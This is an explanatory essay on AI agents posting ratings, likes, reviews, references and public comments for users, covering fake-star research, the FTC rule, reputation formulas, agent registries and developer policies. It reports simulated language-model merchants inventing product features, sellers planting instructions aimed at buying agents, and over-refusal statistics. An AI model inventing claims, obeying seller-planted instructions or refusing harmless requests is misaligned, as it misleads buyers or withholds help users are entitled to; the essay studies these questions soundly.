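GitHub is a website where programmers publish software in collections of files called repositories. Users can "star" a repository to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Others use the number of stars to choose software, although that number correlates only moderately with how much the software is used.

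*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that had at least ten repositories in common, each starred by at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers of stars find the second pattern hard to avoid because they promise quick delivery.

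The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. The researchers then narrowed the results to repositories that had clearly benefited. Each had received more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, making up most of that month's total, and suspected stars made up over 10% of its all-time total. About 90% of these 18,617 repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Many had names that suggested pirated software or game cheats, and the researchers infer that most contained malware.

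Fake stars did little for projects that wanted lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but slightly fewer after that. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more the next month. These are correlations, and an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and write software that few people want.

Glean's *Star a repository for the authenticated user* describes a tool that lets a workplace agent star GitHub repositories on a user's behalf. GitHub bars "rank abuse, such as automated starring or following". Starring one repository because a programmer asked the agent to bookmark it is hardly abuse, but an agent that stars every package it installs is much closer to what the rule describes.

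Suppose thousands of programmers use the same coding agent, and it installs and stars the same ten packages for each of them. Their accounts would show the group pattern that the researchers looked for, even though every account belongs to a real person who uses the software. The star counts would mostly reflect which packages the agent's model tends to select, but other programmers would take them for the opinion of thousands of colleagues.

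AIWG, an add-on for coding agents, asks the user for a star after certain commands succeed, and doesn't ask again if the user answers "No thanks". The user decides, but asking only after a success will bring in more stars than asking after every attempt.

### Whether an agent's like is fake under the FTC rule

Section 465.8 of the FTC rule covers "fake indicators of social media influence", which include likes, followers, views and shares. It bans selling or distributing fake indicators that others can use to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose, and buying or procuring them for that purpose. The ban applies only to people who knew or should have known that the indicators were fake.

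The rule defines likes as fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts, accounts with no real person behind them, or accounts that use someone's personal information without consent. They are also fake if they "otherwise do not reflect" a real individual's or entity's activities, opinions, findings or experiences.

Suppose Ana tells her agent to like the hotel's post about its new lift. Her like is probably genuine, although the rule doesn't define "bot" and a lawyer could argue that a bot generated the like because software pressed the button. The word "otherwise" in the rule suggests that the listed sources are examples of likes that don't reflect anyone's real opinion or activity, and Ana's like reflects her opinion. FTC staff also say that people who follow a business on an influencer's recommendation aren't fake followers, because they are real people who chose to follow it. Ana likewise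 chose to like the post.

The case is less clear if she tells the agent to like everything posted by businesses she has used. She has no opinion of a post she hasn't seen, but she did stay at the hotel, and the definition includes experiences as well as opinions. A court could accept her stay as enough. If the agent also likes posts by businesses she has never heard of, those likes reflect neither her opinions nor her experiences.

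Even then, Ana is unlikely to be liable, because she buys nothing and one unpaid like hardly misrepresents a hotel's popularity. The hotel isn't liable if it did nothing to obtain the like.

By contrast, a company that paid 5,000 people to let their agents like its clients' posts would be selling likes that seem to fall under the last part of the definition. The accounts are real and their owners agreed, but nobody has looked at the posts. The company might reply that the FTC declined to ban all paid likes, saying that they aren't necessarily deceptive. That defence would be stronger if the account owners looked at each post and decided whether they liked it.

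### Recommendations that cost nothing to write

On LinkedIn, a professional networking site, members can endorse a colleague's skill with one click. If agents automatically return every endorsement their users receive, the number of endorsements mostly reflects how many contacts someone has. Hao He and colleagues count stars that GitHub users trade as fake for a similar reason.

A letter of recommendation used to take a manager perhaps an hour, so writing a long one showed some commitment. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and managers write a full page for 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the others. An employer who receives a full page can then be 80% confident that the applicant is strong. If agents write the letters, and 95% of strong applicants and 90% of the others get a full page, the employer's confidence falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for applicants as a whole.

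Losing effort as a sign of the writer's opinion matters more in job references than in hotel reviews. An unhappy guest can give one star, but a manager with doubts rarely writes a bad reference and more often writes a short one or declines. Once agents make every letter long and warm, employers have to rely on facts they can check and on what the manager says by phone.

AI-written recommendation letters can also be unfair. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found significant gender bias in letters by both ChatGPT and Alpaca, another language model. It examined the letters' vocabulary, style and made-up details. The models wrote some letters from only a simple description of the candidate, and others with personal information and work experience as well. Both models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how biased current letters are.

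People's own assessments have similar problems. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) cites earlier research in which written feedback on female medical students was more likely to mention family and children, and studies that found persistent gender differences in the language used to evaluate applicants for medical fellowships. A manager who writes every letter personally may therefore be biased too, but that bias would affect a few dozen people, while bias in a popular model could affect letters from thousands of managers.

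### Three facts and a page of praise

Suppose Ana manages a small accounts team, and Ben, who is leaving, needs a reference. She asks her agent to write a page praising him, and tells it that he worked for her for two years, never missed a deadline and trained two new colleagues.

Those facts take up about three sentences, so the agent fills the rest of the page by writing that Ben is an outstanding professional, that colleagues often sought his advice, and that he is among the best people Ana has managed. She reads the letter, likes it and signs it.

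Ana can make "outstanding" her own word by signing the letter, because the praise is hers to give and she may well agree with it. The claim that colleagues sought his advice is factual, and her signature doesn't make it true. If she doesn't know whether they did, she is vouching for something the agent made up. The comparison with other people she has managed is also risky, because only she can make it and an employer who knows her may give it more weight than the rest of the letter.

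She may not notice how much the agent has added. Röttger and colleagues found that AI text distorts readers' impressions more when the model has only bullet points to work from, and here it has just three facts. With so little information, the model may also fall back on stereotypes, so the same three facts about a woman called Beth might produce a page about how caring she is.

A modest reference could hurt Ben if everyone else's is inflated. That is a good reason to give him a strong letter, but invented praise is a poor way to strengthen it. If the agent asks Ana how Ben trained the new colleagues, she may remember that he wrote a guide the team still uses. That detail would help him more than several paragraphs that could describe anyone.

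### Petitions and public comments

A petition with 20,000 signatures is supposed to show that 20,000 people considered a proposal and decided to support it. If officials only wanted to know what residents would probably say, they could survey a random sample. So an agent that signs for Ana because it predicts she would agree is adding a prediction to a count of decisions. The prediction may also be wrong. Ana cares about clean air, but if she rents out a flat with an old gas heater, she may want to think about the cost before supporting a ban on such heaters.

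In 2025, Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 suspicious emails opposing its proposed fees on manufacturers, distributors and installers of new gas furnaces and water heaters. The fees were meant to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

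The agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, of whom two confirmed sending a message and three said they hadn't. In June 2025 the board rejected the proposal seven to five.

Five replies are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At 15%, that would still be around 3,000 emails. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them, and the agency didn't conclude that AI had written them. The emails also may not have decided the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many people at the board's meeting objected to the cost.

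Similar complaints have come from the Bay Area and Ohio. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle investigation of emails about Bay Area air pollution rules. The newspaper confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, through a platform called Speak4. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the Southern California proposal, so it has a stake in the dispute. In Ohio, some people want a crackdown on seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

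Letters sent with people's consent can still mislead officials. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing custom letters, in place of the identical form letters that many campaigns use. When 20,000 people agree to send a form letter, officials can see that they are supporting one organised campaign. If an AI tool writes a different letter for each person, officials may think that all 20,000 came up with their own arguments. The number of supporters is still correct, but their support looks more independent and more carefully considered than it was.

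The Southern California agency is considering human verification for every comment. That would stop a company from using a list of names without permission. As on review sites, a single identity check wouldn't stop Ana's own agent, so the agency would need her to confirm each comment.

Political endorsements also require deciding whether to go public. Ana's agent may correctly infer from her messages whom she supports for mayor. But she may not want her clients or her sister to know, and if the agent announces her support, it makes that decision for her.

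## Ratings based on the agent's own dealings

Ana slept at the hotel, but her agent booked it, so the agent knows that the city tax appeared late and that the hotel answered its question quickly. Ana may not know either of these things. The agent can rate them without guessing what she thinks, and such guessing is the main fault of default scores. Readers still need to know what the rating covers and why they should believe it.

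### What an agent can and can't observe

An agent can compare the first price it saw for a hotel room with the amount the hotel charged. It can check whether a parcel arrived on the promised date, how long a refund took and whether the cancellation button worked. Anyone with the same records could verify its findings.

The agent can't taste the breakfast, feel the mattress or notice that the receptionist was curt with Ana. Only she can tell it about those things, so any opinion about them is hers. Even for things the agent can observe, its records are incomplete.

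| | What the agent's records show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The first price shown and the final charge | Whether the room was worth it |
| Delivery | When the courier reported delivery | A parcel left in the rain |
| Refund | The date and the amount | The three phone calls Ana made to get it |
| Interface | Whether the agent could finish the booking | Whether a person would find it easy |
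| Staff | How quickly they answered the agent | How they treated Ana |

The interface is the hardest of these to rate, because agents and people can experience it differently. A CAPTCHA that stops an agent may take a person five seconds, while an agent may easily use menus that confuse most people. An agent should therefore write "the checkout worked for an AI agent" rather than "the checkout worked".

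### Whether it is a truthful rating

Suppose the agent posts this under a label that identifies it as software: "Final price €12 above the first price shown. Question answered in 19 minutes." Both statements are true, and nobody will think a guest wrote them. The report may be more reliable than a guest's, because guests forget details and feel sorry for staff. People already use ratings from buyers who aren't ordinary customers. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) mentions a Consumer Reports service that rated online shops on test purchases by its own staff.

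The argument against these ratings is that a star rating is a judgment, and the agent has no basis for making one. Ana might not mind an extra €12, while a student might cancel the booking over it. The agent has no budget of its own, so if it gives three stars, it is either guessing how people would feel or applying a rule that somebody wrote, and readers can't tell which from the label.

This objection applies to unexplained stars but not to the measurements. An agent can post the measurements alone, or it can publish its rule for assigning stars, such as "one star off if the final price is more than 5% above the first", so that the stars summarize something readers can check.

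A truthful, labelled report can still mislead if a site adds it to the wrong total. eBay already posts ratings like this. Since the end of April 2025, according to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, UK sellers have received automatic positive feedback when a tracked order arrives on time and the buyer neither reports a problem nor leaves feedback within seven days. The message reads "Order completed successfully - tracked and on time", and anything the buyer posts later replaces it. eBay's *Get recognised for great service* describes the same scheme for Australia and says buyers aren't notified. Value Added Resource's *eBay Introduces Automatic Positive Feedback For Sellers* reports that the scheme also covers US sellers.

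The automatic message is accurate, but it raises the seller's percentage of positive feedback, and late parcels don't produce automatic negative feedback. Suppose a seller has 1,000 orders and 100 buyers leave feedback, 80 of them positive. Of the 900 buyers who leave none, 800 got their parcels on time and 100 got them late. The automatic messages raise the seller's positive feedback from 80% to 98% (880 out of 900), and the 100 late parcels aren't counted. A separate line, "89% of other orders arrived on time," would use the same records and count the late parcels.

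### Combining many dealings

A useful score should reflect both how often dealings went well and how many there were. Jøsang and Ismail's formula does this. If a seller has had r good dealings and s bad ones, the expected chance that the next one goes well is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, then updates with each dealing. A new seller gets 1/2, and one good dealing raises that to 2/3. A seller with seven good dealings and one bad gets 8/10, or 0.80, while one with 70 good and 10 bad gets 71/82, or 0.87. Both succeeded 87.5% of the time, but the first scores lower because eight dealings are weaker evidence than 80.

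Old dealings can matter less than recent ones. Suppose a hotel has 50 good dealings, changes owners, and then has five bad ones. The basic formula gives 51/57, or 0.89. Jøsang and Ismail allow for "forgetting", which multiplies the earlier counts by a fixed factor each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the hotel's score is 0.57, which gives the next guest a better warning.

Rating different qualities separately also helps. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes separate reputations for different tasks, along with a record of how strictly someone verified the work. If a hotel scores 0.95 for accurate prices and 0.40 for refunds, a traveller would learn little about either from a combined score of 0.68.

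The formula assumes that reports are independent. If 100 agents each report one dealing, 90 good and 10 bad, the formula gives a score of 0.89. But if the agents share a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their reports count as about nine independent ones, and the score falls to 0.83. This correction allows for correlated errors, but it can't detect a mistake that all 100 agents made, such as overlooking the same city tax.

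### Rewarding honest reports

A platform usually can't check whether an agent's report is true. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised peer prediction, a way to reward honesty anyway by comparing each report with another rater's.

Paying raters to agree with each other would fail because it can reward lying. Suppose half of all booking sites are good and half are poor, and agents find the checkout smooth 85% of the time on good sites and 45% of the time on poor ones. Ana's agent runs into a hidden charge, so the site is probably poor, but the next agent still has a 54% chance of a smooth checkout. If the platform paid for agreement, Ana's agent would do better to report "smooth".

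Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of what another agent will say. If Ana's agent reports "faulty", the platform forecasts a 54% chance that the other agent reports "smooth". If it reports "smooth", the forecast is 71%. The agent's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the other agent's actual report. After a faulty checkout, its expected scores are:

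Honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

False report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

The honest report scores higher. The platform can add a constant so that raters never have to pay, and multiply the scores until honesty is worth more than a bribe of a given size.

Honesty is the best choice here only if the other agent is honest too. If both always report "smooth", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which beats telling the truth. Miller and colleagues suggest picking the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for raters to collude. But two copies of one model can get the higher score without colluding, if both overlook the same hidden charge and report "smooth".

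The method suits stable products better than sellers, who can treat one customer well and the next badly. It also assumes that raters want points. An agent has no use for points unless its user or developer does, so the reward has to reach one of them.

### Penalising sellers without knowing the truth

Ratings can also discipline sellers that are AI agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated markets in which 30 language-model merchants wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings but only some of its own product's true features. The researchers counted a feature as invented if the merchant added it and the catalogue didn't support it. They tested four models and repeated the simulation with 30 sets of market conditions.

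Telling the merchants to be honest didn't help much. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were still invented.

The simulated platform couldn't see which features were real. It saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. The researchers designed a penalty that reduces a seller's reputation after each round:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6R) × (D − 0.075), or zero if D is below 0.075

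Here D is the complaint rate, R is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. An honest seller with 5% mistaken complaints is not penalised. For the same excess of complaints, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation is 4.6 times that for a seller with a reputation of zero. It is larger for trusted sellers because buyers scrutinise them less, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

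Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new rule, compared with 96% under a version of the beta formula, which counts mistaken complaints as bad dealings, and 91% under a flat penalty. The new rule also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by cutting dishonest merchants' sales. By itself, it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented much less when the software also added a note after their score fell, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales. When that note stayed in memory, the invented share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

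These agents were sellers, and a formula generated the complaints, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents rate. It does show that a platform needs complaints that help distinguish misled buyers from satisfied ones, because the penalty stopped working when satisfied buyers complained almost as often as misled ones. Ana's agent could help by comparing her new suitcase's label with its listing and reporting any mismatch she confirms.

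### Registries for agents

Agents that hire other agents can already look up ratings in public registries. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes the best-known standard for these registries, which uses blockchains, shared databases that no single company controls. The standard has an identity registry that lists who each agent is and how to reach it, a reputation registry for customers' feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of agents' work. A feedback record contains a number, up to two tags identifying what the number measures, and an optional link to details such as proof of payment.

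*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records, but most registrations were placeholders. Only 3–15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working address. The validation registry wasn't yet in use.

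On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The ratings also use different scales, even under the same tag, so averaging them directly gives a meaningless number. For example, the average of a 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 would be 45.

Most reviewers also seemed to belong to groups under common control. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. Shared funding doesn't prove that one operator runs the accounts, since a company might fund its customers' accounts. But on Base, the blockchain with the most feedback, 87% of rated agents would have no valid feedback without the flagged reviewers. One extra top rating there cost about a quarter of a cent and was enough to raise a typical agent's average to 90 out of 100.

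The original draft would have made this harder, because an agent had to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the task. The deployed version lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operators rate the agent. This avoids giving agents control over who may rate them, but it also allows ratings from people who never dealt with them.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, model version and past behaviour. If the operator and model version were verified, a site could count fifty agents from one operator as a single rater and give less weight to agents that share a model.

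A bad rating is also less of a threat when new identities are cheap. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can either protect its reputation or cheat once and start again under a new name. Suppose a software travel agency expects $500 in future profit from its good name and holds $2,000 of customers' money. If a new name costs almost nothing, the agency gains by taking the money. A $1,600 deposit that it forfeits for cheating would make honesty more profitable, but honest agencies would have to tie up the same amount.

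Another approach uses payments instead of posted ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million small payments by agents over 157 days. To rate an unfamiliar seller for a particular buyer, its method finds other customers of the sellers that buyer already uses, and checks whether those customers also pay the new one. A fraudster can create fake customers for free, but to affect the rating, those customers have to spend real money at sellers the buyer already uses. In simulations, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the targeted buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for a method that only counts shared customers. The method's top-ranked seller was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by popularity.

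Payments are harder to fake than opinions, but less informative. Ana's payment to the hotel looks the same whether or not the lift worked. Repeat purchases are fairly good evidence of satisfaction for the one-cent purchases that dominate this data, but few travellers return to a hotel often enough to provide similar evidence.

### Shared errors and sellers' influence

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent ratings. Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and a version of it with invented features. Each model chose the padded version at least 80% of the time, even when only one feature was invented. In a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. If agents rate only the sellers they buy from, a slower but better seller may never get a rating.

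Agents also rely heavily on ratings when they choose products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating made 14 of 17 models 30–80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. One mistaken rating can therefore lead many other agents to the same seller, and sellers have a strong reason to influence the agents that rate them.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a seller's wording affects agents' choices. They gave models pairs of closely matched products, added one sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, saying that experts recommended a pair of headphones offset a price about 20% higher. With Claude Sonnet, the same sentence offset only 1.6%. A claim that few were left in stock offset less than 2% with either model, but when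 the products were equally priced, GPT-4o chose the one with that claim 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet only 19%.

Some sellers may also address instructions to the agent. In the Magentic simulation, the stronger models mostly resisted these instructions and other manipulation, while weaker ones often paid the manipulative sellers. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and measured purchases rather than ratings.

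An agent can limit the seller's influence by leaving the seller's descriptions out of its rating. If a hotel's final charge differs from its first price by €12, that difference is the same however the hotel describes itself. The hotel's wording can much more easily affect a general verdict such as "excellent service".

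## What an agent should ask, disclose and refuse

Fake-review law mostly doesn't apply to Ana, and review sites can't easily tell who chose a score, so much depends on what her agent does when she asks it to post something. The agent's developer sets some of its limits.

### What developers' policies cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*) gives fake reviews as an example of using fake personas, or impersonating real people, to mislead others about where content comes from or how many people hold a view. Ana's invented review of her cousin's guesthouse doesn't quite fit, because she is a real person using her own name. But the policy also bars misleading information about any "group, entity, or person", which covers her false account of a weekend there.

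OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't mention reviews. Two narrower OpenAI documents do. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits "generating false reviews or testimonials" to deceive others for gain, and the *Commerce policies* forbid merchants who sell through ChatGPT from using fake reviews or fabricated endorsements. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars deceptive actions in general.

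| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Barred by name for ChatGPT agent and for merchants | Barred by name | Covered only by the ban on deception |
| Impersonation | Barred without consent or legal right | Barred for agents without consent | Barred without explicit disclosure, if meant to deceive |
| Hiding AI's part | Barred for ChatGPT agent | Barred if it convinces people they are dealing with a human | Barred to claim that only a human made the content, if meant to deceive |
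| Confirmation before posting | Advised for every post in the guide for developers; looser for ChatGPT Work | Depends on the permission mode | Gemini in Chrome "aims to" ask before submitting a form |

None of these policies mentions a score that an agent picks for a real customer. The closest is Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which bars manipulating online polls and creating "artificial engagement" on social media through likes or comments. A default five-star rating from a genuine buyer might not violate any of the three companies' rules, and it probably doesn't violate the main US rule.

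Rules on confirmation help more with default scores, because they determine whether Ana sees a rating before the agent posts it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's models, lets an agent log in to a site or upload a file if the user allowed it at the start. But the agent should always ask immediately before "sending, posting, submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party", so Ana's permission to sign in doesn't extend to posting a review. The agent may ask her to approve several finished reviews at once, but the request may not include "unclear future steps", so it can't treat "rate everything I buy" as approval for reviews it hasn't written yet.

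OpenAI's looser rule for ChatGPT Work mainly protects the user. For an earlier agent, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* sorted actions by how easy they were to undo and by the possible harm to the user "or others". That test suits reviews better because it also covers harm to travellers.

When the agent asks also matters. Google's assistant Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. At that point Ana has no draft to read, so her "yes" only lets the agent start. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, partly because a user who is offline may be unable to stop them.

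An agent also has to know what to post. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. With a review, it's fairly easy to tell which approach applies. The agent can take the dates of Ana's stay from her booking, but if she hasn't given a score, it has to ask, because readers come to the review for her score.

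### What models do when asked

A model may still write what its developer's policy forbids. There seems to be no published test of how often agents agree to post an invented review, but models have written them for researchers. Meng and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 make up each review's text, its star rating and the number of shoppers who had found it helpful. Ziv and colleagues likewise had GPT-4o-mini generate hotel reviews. Both models are old, and neither was signed in to anyone's account, so these cases don't show what a current agent would do if asked to post an invented review from a user's account.

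General tests give a rough idea of how current models handle requests they ought to refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused between 60% and 98% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test collection. On three older collections that test for needless refusals, they refused at most 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer collection whose harmless prompts are harder to recognise as harmless, they refused between 15% and 45%. Inventing a review as a favour for a cousin probably sounds less dangerous than most of the harmful test requests, so models may refuse it less often.

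The study also separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. On one difficult set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A filter handles suspicious reviews poorly because it just ends the request, whereas a model can ask Ana whether she stayed at the guesthouse or offer to help her write something true.

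### A rule for each way of taking part

The developers' policies settle the question of invented reviews but give little guidance on the other four arrangements. The table lists a proposed rule for each, based on what readers will take the post to mean.

| | Ask the user | Disclose to readers | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated review | For the score, if it's missing, and about any gift or personal tie | Any gift or tie | To add claims |
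| Drafted review | For the score, what was good and what went wrong; then to check the finished text | Any gift or tie; AI's part if the site asks | To add details of the experience that the user hasn't given |
| Standing instruction | For a score and a few words on each purchase, once the user has tried it | Any gift or tie | To post a score the user hasn't chosen |
| Agent's own assessment | For permission to publish it | That software made it, what it observed and how it set any score | To post it as a customer's rating |
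| Invented review | Whether the experience was real, if that's unclear | No notice is enough | To post it, or write it for someone to post |

When a user dictates a review, the agent has little to do and should avoid interfering. It should ask about gifts, because the user may not think to mention a free dinner. One short question can cover both the score and any gifts.

A drafted review needs more questions because the agent has more gaps to fill. The most useful is "What went wrong?", since omissions are hard to spot in a draft. People also approve AI drafts readily, even after a warning, so the agent could list the draft's claims above the text, such as "four stars, quiet room, good breakfast, lift out all Tuesday". If the agent had wrongly added "helpful staff", the user would spot it more easily in a list of five items than in eighty words of prose. The list should work better than a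 general warning, though nobody seems to have tested it on reviews.

The agent should treat a standing instruction as permission to ask Ana for ratings, but not to make them up. If she doesn't reply, it should post nothing, so that a site that publishes how many customers left no rating can count her correctly.

The agent needs Ana's permission to post its own assessment, even if every word is accurate, because a report on a hotel's checkout may reveal that she booked there. It should tell readers that the assessment covers only the booking. If the site has no separate place for such reports and would add the agent's star rating to the guests' average, the agent should keep its assessment to itself or send it to the hotel.

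The rule on invented reviews applies to publishing them. A teacher may want fake reviews for a lesson on spotting them, and Meng and colleagues needed some for their experiment. Anthropic's ban on impersonation and fake personas similarly allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A chatbot that only produces text may have to guess what the user wants it for, but an agent signed in to Ana's account with the review form open knows the text is for publication.

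### An honest complaint

Ana tells her agent, "One star for the suitcase. A wheel came off on the second trip." The agent asks whether the seller has offered her anything for a review, and she says no. It shows her the draft, "One star. A wheel came off on the second trip", and posts it unchanged after she approves it. The agent doesn't suggest two stars or add that delivery was quick. It might mention separately that she may be able to get a refund.

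The agent can't check whether the wheel came off. It could demand a photograph, but a photograph doesn't show how the wheel broke, and honest customers would do most of the extra work. It could instead refuse whenever a request looks suspicious. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with an honest review and 50 with an invented one, and the agent refuses 15% of the honest requests and 90% of the invented ones. It turns away 45 users with invented reviews and 150 with honest ones, so 77% of the people it refuses did nothing wrong.

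The agent should therefore refuse only when the user's own words, or clear evidence, show that the experience didn't happen. Competent liars will get past this rule, as they already get past the review form, but the agent can believe Ana about the wheel without questioning her.

When the evidence is weaker, the agent should ask the user about it. If Ana describes a weekend at the guesthouse but her train tickets suggest she was in another city, the agent can ask which weekend she means, since she may have mixed up the dates. A missing booking is even weaker evidence, because a friend could have paid for the room.

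### "Give it five stars, I never went"

Ana then asks for a favour: "Give my cousin's guesthouse five stars. I never went, but she needs the reviews." The agent has nothing to verify, because Ana has said she never stayed there. It can decline without lecturing her about fraud: "I can't post a guest review of a place you haven't stayed in. I could help you write a post on your own page saying that your cousin runs it." That post would give the cousin some publicity, and Ana's friends would know why she is recommending the guesthouse.

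Ana might answer, "Fine, just click the stars and leave the text out." In sales, following a refused request with a smaller one that now seems reasonable is called "door in the face." Ana's smaller request has the same fault as the first, since five stars on a booking site imply a stay even without text. If she says instead that she did go after all, the agent should ask what she meant earlier, which she can easily explain if she was joking.

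Ana could also have another chatbot write the review in seconds and post it herself. A broker of fake reviews certainly would, so the agent's refusal won't do much about professional fraud. But Ana is doing a favour that seems harmless, and some people in her position will drop the idea if it takes effort. In the laboratory game that Sterner describes, players altered their ratings less often when it cost more. The other chatbot may refuse too, and even if it doesn't, Ana still has to post the review.

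### A refund for five stars

After Ana posts her complaint, the seller emails her, "We will refund your $80 if you change your review to five stars." Her agent may read the email before she does, but it mustn't act on the offer, because OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat emails as third-party content, which never counts as the user's permission.

Suppose Ana reads it and says, "Take the money and change it." The agent should refuse to post five stars, since she has just said the suitcase deserves one star. But it can still help her get the $80 she wants. The wheel came off on the second trip, so she may well be entitled to a refund without any review, and the agent can write to the seller to ask for one.

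Adding "I received a refund for this review" wouldn't make the deal acceptable. According to FTC staff, a business that pays for five-star reviews breaks the rule even if it asks reviewers to disclose the payment. They say the rule doesn't forbid paying to have a review removed, but paying customers to change or remove truthful negative reviews may break the FTC Act because it distorts what people think of the product. So if the seller offers $80 for deleting the complaint instead, the agent should turn that down too.

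Ana may still change her mind for a good reason. If the seller sends a new suitcase with no conditions attached and it survives ten trips, she could give three stars, which would be her own judgement, and tell readers that a wheel broke on the first suitcase and the seller replaced it.

The FTC rule does allow a refund in return for an honest review, good or bad. The agent can post whatever score Ana chooses if the review mentions the refund and the site accepts paid reviews.

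### "Rate everything I buy"

Ana may want to help other shoppers without filling in forms. The agent can agree to most of this and say, "I'll ask you about things once you've had time to use them, and post what you tell me." At the end of the month, it sends her one message listing a kettle, a pair of boots and a hotel. She answers, "Boots 5, dry after a week of rain. Hotel 4, lift broken on Tuesday. Skip the kettle." It shows her the two finished reviews, and she approves them together.

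She has spent perhaps a minute on this. If that is still too much, the agent can ask only about products and hotels with few ratings, where her opinion is most useful to others.

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Don't ask me. Give everything five stars unless I complain." The agent should refuse, even though she means well and has bought every item. She may not complain about a kettle because she hasn't taken it out of the box, and shoppers would still see five stars from a verified buyer. The agent can offer to rate deliveries by a rule she chooses, on sites that keep delivery ratings separate, or to post nothing, which harms no one.

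### What a notice should say

The agent may need to tell readers that AI chose the words, that the reviewer has no first-hand experience, or that someone paid for the review. These facts affect readers in different ways, so a single label such as "AI-assisted" can't cover them all.

AI help with wording is usually the least important thing to disclose. If Ana supplied the score and every claim, a notice that AI worded her review wouldn't change what a traveller does. A notice could even mislead travellers about a review by Tomás, who dictates because he can't use his hands, if they took "written with AI" to mean that software had judged the hotel. The agent should add a notice if the site asks for one, and it should never deny that it helped write the review.

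Read literally, OpenAI's ban on "concealing the role of AI technology" might require a notice on every review that ChatGPT's agent drafts. Google bars users only from claiming, with intent to deceive, that a human alone made the content. Google's rule suits reviews better, because readers don't usually take the lack of a notice to mean that nobody helped with spelling and grammar. They do assume that the guest chose the star rating. If the agent chose it, leaving out the notice hides something important, but asking the guest for a score is a better solution than adding a notice.

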